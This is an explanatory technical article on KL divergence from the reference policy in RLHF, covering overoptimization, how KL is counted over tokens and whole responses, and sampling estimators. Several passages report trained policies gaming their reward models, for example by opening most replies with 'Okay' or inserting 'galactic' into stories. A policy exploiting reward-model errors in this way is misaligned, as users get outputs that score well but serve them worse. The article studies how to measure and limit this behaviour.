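# KL divergence from the reference policy as a measure of distribution shift

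## What is measured, and why is it read as distance from the reward model's data?

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy compares a language model after optimization with the model it started from, which is the reference policy. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then adjust the language model so that its responses score well by those predictions. The KL divergence is zero when both language models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the optimized model comes to favour responses that the original would rarely have produced. Many researchers also read it as a measure of distribution shift, meaning how far the responses have moved from the reward model's training data, and therefore how far the reward model's predictions can still be trusted.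 This second reading does not follow from the definition and needs a separate argument.

### From a language model to overoptimization

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities across a response y gives π(y|x), the probability of the whole response to a prompt x. In this sense the model is a policy, a distribution over responses for each prompt. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, fine-tuned a copy of a pretrained model and kept the original fixed as the reference policy, π_ref. In current systems, the reference policy is most often a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses).

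Next, a labeler reads a prompt with two or more responses and picks the best one. In an example that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take from a public dataset in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one model said the president of South Africa was Jacob Zuma, and another said Cyril Ramaphosa but cautioned that this could have changed. The labeler preferred the second answer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, usually a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that returns a single score r(x, y). The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ at σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A response that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Developers train the model to make the recorded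 choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to every score changes no prediction, and developers set the zero point by convention. The prompts and responses in these comparisons come from the reward model training distribution, D.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling are the two common ways to optimize against the scores. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million rounds of this. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the weights. The result is still a new policy, because the selection changes the probabilities of the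 responses.

The score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for true quality, and the reward model error is the proxy reward minus the true reward. Both methods select for high scores, so they select good responses and also responses that the reward model overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the word overoptimization for the stage at which true reward falls as proxy reward rises. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had already reported this effect with human judges. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavy optimization made them worse, until higher scores went with summaries people liked less.

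### The average log ratio

For a single response y, the log ratio is log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is positive if the policy makes the response likelier than the reference policy does, and negative if it makes it less likely. The KL is the average log ratio over responses that the policy itself generates, averaged again over prompts:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_x E_{y∼π(·|x)} [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

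Suppose there is one prompt with four possible answers. The density ratio in the table is π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x).

| Answer | π_ref | π | Density ratio | Log ratio | π × log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | −1.386 | −0.139 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 | −0.405 | −0.081 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.50 | 0.405 | 0.122 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.00 | 1.386 | 0.555 |

The last column adds up to 0.46. Most of that comes from answer 4, which has become four times as likely and which the policy now gives often. Answers 1 and 2 lower the sum, though the total can never fall below zero. If the policy had not changed on a second, equally common prompt, the average over both prompts would be 0.23.

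KL calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72, in probability. At a KL of 0.46 nats, responses from the policy are, by geometric mean, e^0.46 ≈ 1.6 times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculate the KL with a formula from the summarization paper, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

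The order of the two distributions matters. KL(π‖π_ref) weights each response by the policy's own probability of giving it. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the value therefore becomes large when the policy puts substantial probability on responses to which the reference policy gives little. Responses that the policy has stopped giving hardly count. With the same four answers, a policy that always gives answer 1 is at log(1/0.4) = 0.92 nats, and one that always gives answer 4 is at log(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats. The opposite order, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference policy's samples and is infinite in both cases, because the policy never produces three of the answers that the reference policy produces. The first order is the natural one for judging a reward model, because the reward model only has to score what the policy now writes.

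People in the field often say "KL distance", which Lambert calls a colloquial term because KL lacks the properties of a true distance. A true distance is the same in both directions, but KL can change when the two policies are swapped. Both orders give 0.46 in the table because its two columns of probabilities are mirror images. But if a prompt has two answers, and the reference policy gives the second a probability of 0.1 while the policy gives it 0.5, then KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.51 nats and KL(π_ref‖π) is 0.37.

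A distance must also satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, but KL does not. Suppose that halfway through training the policy gave the second answer with probability 0.3. The KL of the halfway policy from the reference policy is 0.15 nats, and the KL of the final policy from the halfway policy is 0.09. These add up to 0.24 nats, less than half the final policy's KL of 0.51 from the reference policy. Adding up the KLs between successive checkpoints therefore does not give the KL from the reference policy. For small changes KL behaves more like the square of a distance, which is why Gao and colleagues write their formulas in terms of its square root.

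### From "close to the reference" to "reliable scores"

The definition of KL divergence includes neither the reward model nor its training data, so the policy in the table would still be at 0.46 nats if we replaced a perfect reward model with a useless one.

Ziegler and colleagues collected their first comparisons by sampling four continuations of each text from the reference policy and asking a labeler to choose the best. Their reward model learned from the kind of text that the reference policy tends to write, and a model fitted to one distribution often predicts worse on another. The scores should hold while the policy stays close to the reference and produces responses like those the labelers judged, but they become extrapolations if it moves far away and produces kinds of responses that no labeler compared. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β times the log ratio from the reward model's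 score r, which on average subtracts β times the KL. They wrote that one purpose of this KL penalty was to stop the policy from "moving too far from the range where r is valid", and warned that a policy very different from the reference would expose the reward model to a large distributional shift.

The penalty is older than this justification. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) brought KL control to models that generate sequences. It used a model already trained on data as the "prior policy" and maximized reward minus KL. The aim was to raise the reward while staying close to what the model had learned from data. The question of applying a reward model to outputs unlike its own training data had not yet come up.

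Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) made a similar argument earlier, in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They trained chatbots on a fixed batch of recorded conversations, without letting the new policy try out its own replies. Their method estimates the future reward of each possible next word. These estimates are noisy where the batch has few examples, so a policy that always picks the highest estimate will tend to pick an overestimate. They argued that penalizing KL from a pretrained model steers the policy toward choices that are "realistic, and likely to be in the batch". They were concerned with errors in estimates of future reward, but largely the same reasoning applies to a reward model.

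Stiennon and colleagues then argued that the KL term keeps the policy's outputs from becoming too different from those the reward model was trained on, and the argument spread in this form. Their comparisons came from several sources, not only the reference policy, so the reward model's data already matched that policy only loosely. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) repeats the point almost word for word. A recent theory text, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes the KL term as keeping the policy "near the region where the reward model was trained".

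The KL penalty's early success is limited evidence that KL measures distance from the reward model's data, because the penalty also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few responses and keeps the text coherent. In one set of experiments, Ziegler and colleagues used an existing sentiment classifier as the true reward. Even a policy trained directly on that classifier, with no reward model error, needed the KL constraint to keep it from drifting into incoherent text. Comparing reward models trained with and without fresh data gives stronger evidence. In 71% of cases, labelers preferred Reddit summaries from a policy whose reward model kept receiving new comparisons of the policy's own samples to summaries from a policy whose reward model had learned only from the original model's samples. On the simpler task of continuing a text in a given style, the two approaches performed about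 equally well. These results fit the idea that drift makes the reward model's scores less reliable, but they also suggest that the damage depends heavily on the task.

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives a rival account of the penalty that does not mention the reward model's data. It describes the motivation for the penalty as "not widely understood" and treats the whole procedure as Bayesian inference. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where the reference policy is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and β sets how strongly the evidence counts. On this account, the penalty would make sense even with a perfect reward model. The KL would then measure how far the evidence had moved the policy from the prior, and a high value would not indicate a problem. One can accept this account and still believe that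 reward models fail far from their data, but one can no longer presume that KL was designed to detect that failure.

### Who penalizes KL in 2026, and who only watches it

In the 29 November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular way to restrain the policy and says most RLHF implementations use it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a policy may exploit reward model errors without such a penalty.

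Developers differ on whether to keep the KL penalty for reasoning models, where much of the training rewards answers that a program can check. Lambert reports that many dropped it there as training runs grew longer and the rewards became harder to exploit. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the removal common practice and reports that it led to neither overoptimization nor instability. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) lists a KL weight of zero. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without the penalty because the developers' two graphics processors could not hold the policy and a reference model at once. Such a run also produces no KL values unless someone loads the reference model afterwards.

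Others keep a small penalty. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2026) sets β at 0.01. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) compared training with and without the KL term, found little effect on final scores and kept it for stability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) recommends different strengths for different domains, with a weak penalty or none for mathematics. *Euston* (2026), which trains a model to judge mathematical statements true or false, uses 0.001 and considers this so permissive that a separate test of the model's general abilities is essential. It rewards answers that match the known label and uses no reward model, so there is no training distribution D for the policy to leave. In such a run, KL can instead indicate change from the starting model, including the loss of older skills.

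A training report that gives only the coefficient β does not show how far the policy moved from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs. For some experiments they therefore varied β during training, raising it by up to 2% per step when the KL was above a chosen target and lowering it when the KL was below.

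Some KLs in training reports are measured from models other than the reference policy. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces a late stage of reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a single model learns to imitate more than ten specialist models by minimizing a weighted sum of its KLs from them. The formula is the same, but here a low value means that the model has moved close to its teachers.

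Many researchers also use KL purely as a measurement. Lambert notes that they follow it closely during training because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), researchers commonly compare reinforcement learning methods at a fixed KL from the initial model and consider the one that earns more reward better. Gao and colleagues set β to zero in all their reinforcement learning runs, except in one experiment on the penalty itself, and used KL only to measure how far each policy had moved.

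## How is KL counted over the tokens of a response?

A language model writes a response one token at a time, so software computes KL from the next-token probabilities at each position. Adding these token-level values over a response gives the sequence-level KL, which compares the policy's distribution over whole responses with the reference policy's. Papers and training libraries often report an average per token instead, which can rank two policies in the opposite order from the sum.

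### The chain rule

Write a response y as the tokens y₁, …, y_T, where y_T is a special token that ends the response, and let y_<t stand for the tokens before position t. Each policy's probability for y is a product of next-token probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = Σ_t [log π(y_t|x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)]

The sequence-level KL is the average of the left side over responses from the policy. To average the right side, hold the earlier tokens fixed and average over the next one. The term at position t then becomes the KL between two next-token distributions. Averaging over the beginnings that the policy writes gives the chain rule:

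KL(π‖π_ref) = E_x E_{y∼π(·|x)} Σ_t KL(π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·|x, y_<t))

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the same identity. They add that minimizing each token's term separately follows only part of the gradient, because it leaves out the token's effect on the divergence at later tokens. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also shows this omission.

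Suppose the reference policy starts a response with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, while the policy uses each half the time. That step has a KL of 0.51 nats. After A, both policies stop. After B, they choose between C and D. The reference policy picks C 10% of the time and the policy picks it 50% of the time, so this step also has a KL of 0.51 nats. The policy reaches it in only half its responses, so the sequence-level KL is 0.51 + 0.5 × 0.51 = 0.77 nats. Computing the KL directly from the probabilities of the three possible responses (A, BC and BD) gives the same number.

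The token KLs have to be computed on partial responses sampled from the policy. The reference policy reaches the second choice only one time in ten, so averaging the same token KLs over responses sampled from the reference policy would give 0.56 nats, which is not the KL in either direction.

The sum must also include the decision to stop, as *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) states explicitly. If the reference policy would end a response after the first sentence 1% of the time and the policy does so 90% of the time, this decision alone contributes 3.8 nats. Code that leaves out the end token would miss this contribution. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) describes training a model to imitate a teacher by minimizing a KL over the teacher's most likely tokens. The method adds the stop tokens to that list so that the model learns when to stop even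 if the teacher ranks stopping low.

### Sums and averages

Take a sample of two responses, one with 10 tokens and one with 990, whose token KLs add up to 5 nats each.

| Count | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over each response, averaged over responses | (5 + 5) / 2 | 5 nats |
| Average over all tokens pooled together | 10 / 1,000 | 0.01 nats |
| Average within each response, then over responses | (0.5 + 0.005) / 2 | 0.25 nats |

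Only the sum estimates the sequence-level KL. Pooling weights all tokens equally, so long responses have the most influence on the average. If we average within each response first, every response has the same weight, and a token in the short response counts 99 times as much as a token in the long one. Reinforcement learning researchers call the prompt plus the tokens so far a state, so an average over the states that the policy visits is the same as the pooled average.

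Multiplying the pooled average by the mean response length gives the sum (0.01 × 500 = 5 nats). This does not work for the average of averages, which is about 0.25 and would give about 126 nats.

All three conventions are in use. The best-of-n formula that Gao and colleagues use and the penalty of Ziegler and colleagues both count KL over whole responses. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) divides the sequence-level KL by the mean response length, which gives the pooled average. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* averages its losses within each response first.

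Training logs are harder to interpret because their documentation can be unclear about how KL is averaged, so one has to check the code before comparing them. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes the KL logged by its PPO trainer as a mean, which could be over responses or over tokens. The trainer also logs entropy, which it sums over tokens and then averages over responses. For GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt, Hugging Face again describes an average KL. Swift, another training library, uses nearly the same description and logs the value only when the KL penalty is nonzero.

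The per-token average also depends on how the tokenizer splits text. If two policies differ by 0.6 nats in whether they use a certain rare word, the average is 0.6 when the word is one token and 0.2 when it is three, while the sum is 0.6 either way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that rare words split into more pieces receive a higher total KL, though it also notes that the pieces after the first are largely predictable. Splitting does not add KL by itself, so a higher total would have to come from the policies learning different probabilities under different tokenizers.

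### The effect of length

A response of 1,000 tokens at 0.01 nats each and a response of 20 tokens at 0.5 nats each both have a total KL of 10 nats. Each token is typically about 1% more likely under the policy than under the reference policy in the long response, and about 65% more likely in the short one. A total of 10 nats means that each response as a whole is typically e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy.

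If responses grow from 500 to 1,000 tokens at a steady 0.01 nats per token, the sequence-level KL doubles from 5 to 10 nats, while the per-token average stays the same. Very little of this increase needs to come from the change in stopping probability. If the reference policy stops with probability 1 in 500 at every token and the policy with probability 1 in 1,000, that difference adds only about 0.3 nats over a whole response. The rest comes from differences in wording, which can occur at twice as many tokens.

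Measurements by Li and colleagues show that the choice between per-token and summed KL can change which policy appears to have moved further. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on one reward at a time. One copy was rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems, and another for any response under 200 tokens. The per-token KL from the starting model was 0.29 nats for correctness and 3.47 for brevity, so by this measure the brevity policy had moved twelve times as far. But training for brevity can shrink responses to about nine tokens, while correctness training leaves them at several hundred. Summed over the response, the KL is about 31 nats for nine tokens at 3.47 nats each, and 87 nats for 300 tokens at 0.29. The correctness policy has the larger total once its responses are longer than about 108 tokens.

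Li and colleagues chose the per-token average so they could compare policies with different response lengths. They used it to decide which of several rewards to trust, assuming that the reward that moves the policy least is the least likely to have been exploited through a shortcut. This led them to choose correctness in every setting they tested. The sum would probably have led them to choose brevity in this pair, which favours the average for spotting degenerate behaviour.

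### Where the change sits

Neither the sum nor the average shows whether a few tokens changed a lot or many changed a little. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The DAPO version had no KL penalty and a looser limit on how far an update could raise a token's probability, while the SimpleRL version was more tightly constrained. Each trained model wrote 32 responses to every problem in AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics competition, and the team compared its next-token distributions with the base model's at each position in those responses.

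They used the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a relative of KL. It starts from the midpoint M of the two distributions, which gives each token the average of its two probabilities:

JS(π_ref, π) = ½ KL(π_ref‖M) + ½ KL(π‖M)

JS is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. It also stays finite when one distribution gives zero probability to a token that the other uses. The team needed this property because they compared distributions after cutting off unlikely tokens, as the sampler does. For the choice between A and B above, JS is 0.10 and KL is 0.51. The gap is much larger for extreme changes. If the policy always picks a token to which the reference policy gives a probability of one in a million, KL is 13.8 nats and JS is just under log 2. Unlike token KLs, ordinary token JS values do not add up to the value for whole responses.

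More than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL had near-zero divergence. Cutting off unlikely tokens creates some of these zeros, because two distributions become identical if only the same single token remains in both. But the pattern also held with estimates of the full distributions. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed far more positions, so fine-tuning does not always produce sparse change. On average, the divergence was highest near the start of a response and rose slightly again towards the end, where the model formats its answer and stops.

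The team then tested how much the changed positions mattered. In one test, the base model generated the response, but the trained model supplied the token wherever the JS divergence between their next-token distributions exceeded a threshold. The other test reversed the models' roles. The table gives the results for AIME 2024, excluding swaps that left the token unchanged.

| Trained version | Main writer | Tokens replaced per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
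|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping a few percent of the tokens was therefore enough to produce almost the whole gain in accuracy, or to remove it. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, and even the first few swaps had a measurable effect. Many of the base model's substitute tokens looked reasonable to a human reader but still led to errors in the reasoning.

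Part of this result is unsurprising given the chain rule. When the trained model chooses the token at every high-divergence position, the mixture's remaining KL from the trained model comes only from the other positions. If those KLs have a small sum, the mixture must behave much like the trained model. The small number of replacements needed is more informative. The study does not establish what share of the sequence-level KL lies at those positions, because JS compresses large differences and hundreds of tiny KLs can still add up to a substantial total. Its models were also trained on answer checks, whereas a reward model built from preferences may encourage broader changes of style.

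Preference training can also concentrate changes in a few tokens. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counselling model against a reward model built from psychologists' judgments. The reward model's score kept rising, but quality on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. Over the same training, the share of replies starting with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. If the reference policy started one reply in 1,000 this way, the choice of whether to start with "Okay" would alone contribute about 3.5 nats. Over a reply of 350 tokens, this averages to 0.01 nats per token, which a slight change of style at every position could also produce. Logging the largest token KL as well as the average would distinguish the two cases. The training library Twinkle-kit logs such a maximum,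 though apparently for the change since an earlier version of the policy. In its example output, the maximum is 0.15 and the approximate average is 0.003.

KL can also be split by meaning. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* groups responses by the action they would cause an agent's software to carry out. The sequence-level KL is then the KL between the two distributions over actions, plus the average KL in wording among responses that lead to the same action. A total of ten nats could therefore come almost entirely from changes in wording or mostly from changes in the actions.

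Averages over prompts hide differences in a similar way. If 99 prompts are at 1 nat and one is at 101, the average is 2 nats, the same as if every prompt were at 2. On the extreme prompt, the policy writes text that the reference policy would almost never produce. In a creative-writing run by Baldo and colleagues, nearly all stories ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. For a prompt about space travel, the word may add little KL, because the reference policy would often use it anyway. For a prompt where only one reference story in 1,000 contains the word, the KL is at least 6.9 nats if the policy always uses it. Showing the spread across prompts would reveal such cases if the sample includes them.

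### Reasoning that the reward model never receives

Many current models write a reasoning trace before the reply. As Baldo and colleagues note, most reward models score only the reply, but the KL of the full output covers both parts:

KL(trace and reply) = KL(trace) + average KL(reply given trace)

If a response has 2,000 reasoning tokens and 200 reply tokens, each contributing 0.005 nats, the total KL is 11 nats, and 10 of those come from reasoning that the reward model never receives. The mathematics models in *Sparse but Critical* have the same problem, because the reward depended on the final answer while much of the text counted toward the KL was intermediate steps.

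Leaving the reasoning tokens out of the sum does not fix this. Suppose each trace ends with an answer, which both policies would copy faithfully into the reply. The reply tokens then add almost nothing to the KL, even if training has led the policy to completely different answers. The relevant quantity is the KL between the two policies' distributions over replies, regardless of which traces led to them. Computing it exactly would mean summing the probability of a reply over every possible trace, which is not feasible. However, it can never exceed the KL of trace and reply together, so that total is an upper limit on the drift in the replies the reward model scores.

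Some evidence suggests that unscored reasoning drifts substantially. In the creative-writing run, the share of traces naming the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model did not score the traces. That change requires at least 2 nats of KL in the traces. Baldo and colleagues suggest that habits rewarded in replies can carry over into reasoning, because the reply depends on the trace. If so, the KL in the reasoning comes partly from optimizing the replies. However, their figures give only the frequencies of particular patterns, so they do not show how the total KL divides between reasoning and reply.

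### Which count suits the reward model

A reward model gives each whole response one score, and its training distribution D consists of whole responses to prompts. The sequence-level KL is therefore the natural measure of drift, because it measures how the probabilities of whole responses have changed. A policy that makes every sentence slightly more flattering may have a per-token KL of only 0.01 nats, but this adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. The reward model is then scoring a plainly flattering response, perhaps of a kind that labelers rarely saw.

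Mathematical bounds on a policy's behavior also depend on the total KL. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures the average similarity between two responses from the same model and bounds how much this average can differ between two models. At a fixed per-token KL, the bound grows with the square root of the response length. It becomes useless once the sequence-level KL reaches one nat, which happens after 100 tokens at 0.01 nats per token.

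Li and colleagues show that a large sum can come from long, correct solutions, and a smaller one from a policy that has stopped solving problems. Their rewards came from fixed checks, so there was no reward model training data from which a policy could drift, but their result is still a reason not to rank policies by the sum alone when response lengths differ greatly. Reporting the sequence-level KL with the mean response length solves much of this problem, because readers can then calculate the pooled per-token average. They can't recover the sum from a per-token average reported without the length.

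## How accurately can KL be estimated from samples?

Nobody can compute the sequence-level KL between two neural language models exactly, because the definition sums over every possible response. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different 20-token responses. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) cites a proof that the exact calculation is hard even for some far simpler language models. But the log ratio of a single response is easy to compute, so researchers estimate the KL by sampling responses from the policy and averaging their log ratios.

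An estimator is the formula that turns those samples into an estimate of the KL. It is biased if its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure would differ from the true KL. Drawing more responses does not necessarily remove this bias, but it does reduce random variation. Four times as many independent responses halve the estimate's standard deviation.

### Four estimators

Write ℓ for the log ratio of one sampled response. The common estimators are:

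k1 = ℓ

k2 = ℓ²/2

k3 = ℓ + e^(−ℓ) − 1

Rao-Blackwellized = Σ_t KL(π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·|x, y_<t))

The plain log ratio, k1, is an unbiased estimator of the KL because the KL is defined as the average log ratio. However, its variance is high, so single values and even the average of a small batch can be negative, although the true KL never is.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, recommended k2 as "a good (though biased) estimator". The estimate is never negative, and for two nearby policies its average is close to the KL. For distant policies it can be badly wrong. If every response had a log ratio of 10, the KL would be 10 nats and k2 would give 50 nats.

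Schulman's other form, k3, adds e^(−ℓ) − 1, which is π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x) − 1, to the log ratio ℓ. The added term averages zero over the policy's samples, as long as the policy gives some probability to everything the reference policy can write, because weighting π_ref/π by π and summing gives the total probability under π_ref, which is 1. The term tends to be low when ℓ is high, so it acts as a control variate and cancels part of the noise. k3 is also never negative, because z − 1 is at least log z for any positive z, and here z is π_ref/π.

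The term that k3 adds to k1 to reduce variance can instead increase it. Amini and colleagues' formulas imply that k3 has less variance than k1 only when the variance of π_ref/π is less than twice the sum of KL(π‖π_ref) and KL(π_ref‖π). Giving the added term a weight other than 1 can minimize the variance, but the estimate may then be negative.

The Rao-Blackwellized estimator, which Amini and colleagues introduced for language models, uses the chain rule for token KLs. At each position of a sampled response, it replaces the sampled token's log ratio with the exact average over all the tokens the policy could have sampled, so only the prefixes remain random. The estimator is unbiased, never negative, and never has more variance than k1. It needs the full next-token distributions of both models, but a model already computes its full distribution when it scores a token, so the computing time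 grows at the same rate as for k1.

The table applies these formulas to the small example used for the chain rule. The policy generates A, BC and BD with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, while the reference policy generates them with probabilities of 90%, 1% and 9%. The true KL is 0.77 nats.

| Response | k1 | k2 | k3, whole response | k3, summed over tokens | Rao-Blackwellized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
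| A | −0.59 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| BC | 3.22 | 5.18 | 2.26 | 1.62 | 1.02 |
| BD | 1.02 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Average over the policy | 0.77 | 1.51 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Standard deviation | 1.56 | 2.12 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.26 |

Here k2 gives about double the true value. Both versions of k3 are right on average, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the token-by-token sum is unbiased in general. Training libraries commonly use this sum. Each ratio in it covers one token and is usually much less extreme than the ratio for a whole response.

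Tang and Munos compared the first three estimators in a simulation small enough to compute the KL exactly. With few samples, k2 had a smaller average squared error than k1 because its lower variance outweighed its bias, but with many samples its error was larger than k1's. k3 was generally more accurate than k1.

### A test on film reviews

Amini and colleagues started with a GPT-2 model already trained to write film reviews, and tuned a copy to write positive ones. For each of several thousand prompts, they sampled four reviews, used a sentiment classifier to pick the better of each pair, and tuned the copy directly on these preferences. They then sampled 4,000 continuations from the tuned model for each of 512 new prompts, which were the first two to eight tokens of real reviews. The table shows each estimator's average and standard deviation, in nats.

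| Estimator | 1 response per prompt | 5 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 on whole responses | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| k3 with the best weight | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The standard deviations appear to describe the average over all 512 prompts. If so, k1 has a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats across responses, and a batch of 256 responses would have a standard error of about 0.23 nats, or 3% of the total. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator has roughly half the variance, so it needs about half as many responses for the same precision. Even the plain average is accurate enough here to distinguish a KL of 6 from a KL of 7.

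k3 did much worse than k1, with a standard deviation 16 times as large and an average that was 0.48 nats too low. The two estimators differ only by the average of π_ref/π − 1. A gap of 0.48 therefore means that the ratio averaged about 0.52 over some two million samples, although its true average is 1.

The scatter comes from negative reviews. The reference policy writes them often and the tuned policy hardly ever does, so π_ref/π is enormous when one appears. Suppose the reference policy writes a negative review half the time and the tuned policy writes one once in a million responses. The ratio for such a review is about 500,000. A batch of 1,000 responses will almost always contain none, and k3 will then be about 0.5 nats too low. If the batch does contain one, the k3 estimate jumps by about 500 nats. The same review contributes a log ratio of −13 to k1, which lowers the batch average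 by about 0.013 nats.

Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability in computing the ratio. Responses too rare to appear even in two million samples would produce the same shortfall, and their data do not clearly separate the two explanations. The problem was worst for prompts that opened in a neutral or negative tone, for which the original model wrote more negative reviews. Their result applies to k3 on whole responses and does not show that the token-by-token version fails in the same way, although a single token that the policy has almost stopped using can still cause a large jump in the estimate.

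### Rare responses and clipping

Part of a policy's KL can also come from responses that a batch seldom contains. Suppose a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a response from a certain group, and each response in the group has a log ratio of 30. The reference policy would produce one about once in 10^16 attempts. The group adds 30 × 0.001 = 0.03 nats to the KL. The probability that a batch of 256 responses contains none of them is 0.999^256, or about 77%, and the estimate then misses the 0.03 nats. If the batch contains one, it adds 30/256 ≈ 0.12 nats, about four times the group's real contribution. These errors cancel on average, so k1 is still unbiased, but a single batch will probably underestimate the group's contribution. It takes about 3,000 responses to have a 95% chance of including one from the group.

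The Rao-Blackwellized estimator helps with some of these cases. If the group starts with one unusual token that accounts for the whole log ratio of 30, the estimate from every sample includes the exact KL at the first token, whether or not the policy picked that token. But if the 30 nats build up over many later tokens, the estimator misses most of them unless a sampled response starts the same way.

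Developers sometimes limit the influence of extreme samples by clipping, which replaces any log ratio above a threshold τ with τ and any below −τ with −τ. Clipping reduces the scatter of the estimates but introduces a bias, which *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Kenton Tang, Chen and He, 2026) analyses mathematically. The bias can be as large as the average amount cut off, and drawing more responses does not remove it. With τ = 10, the rare group described above contributes 0.01 nats instead of 0.03. When a policy has moved far from the reference, most large log ratios are positive, so clipping makes the KL look smaller than it is. If every response had a log ratio of 30, the clipped estimate would be 10, and it would stay at 10 if the policy moved further.

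Kenton Tang and colleagues derive a threshold that balances the two errors. For n prompts with K responses each, and an allowed failure probability δ, it clips this share of responses:

2 × (√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK)))

With 1,000 prompts, four responses each and δ = 0.05, the rule clips 14% of responses. It minimizes a worst-case bound on the error of the whole training objective, and the paper does not test it in experiments. It seems to clip far too much for measuring drift, because the responses it clips are the ones whose probabilities have changed most.

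The same analysis helps decide how to split a fixed amount of compute between new prompts and extra responses. Extra responses to the same prompts do not remove the error from using too few prompts. If every response takes the same compute, the bound is lowest with one response to each of as many prompts as possible. If processing a new prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating a response, four responses per prompt is best.

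### Samples from another policy

All these formulas assume that the responses were sampled from the policy whose KL is being estimated. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for a reinforcement learning library, warns that on tokens from any other source, k3 is still non-negative but no longer estimates the KL in either direction. This mismatch can occur if a program excludes unlikely tokens when sampling but computes log ratios from the full distributions.

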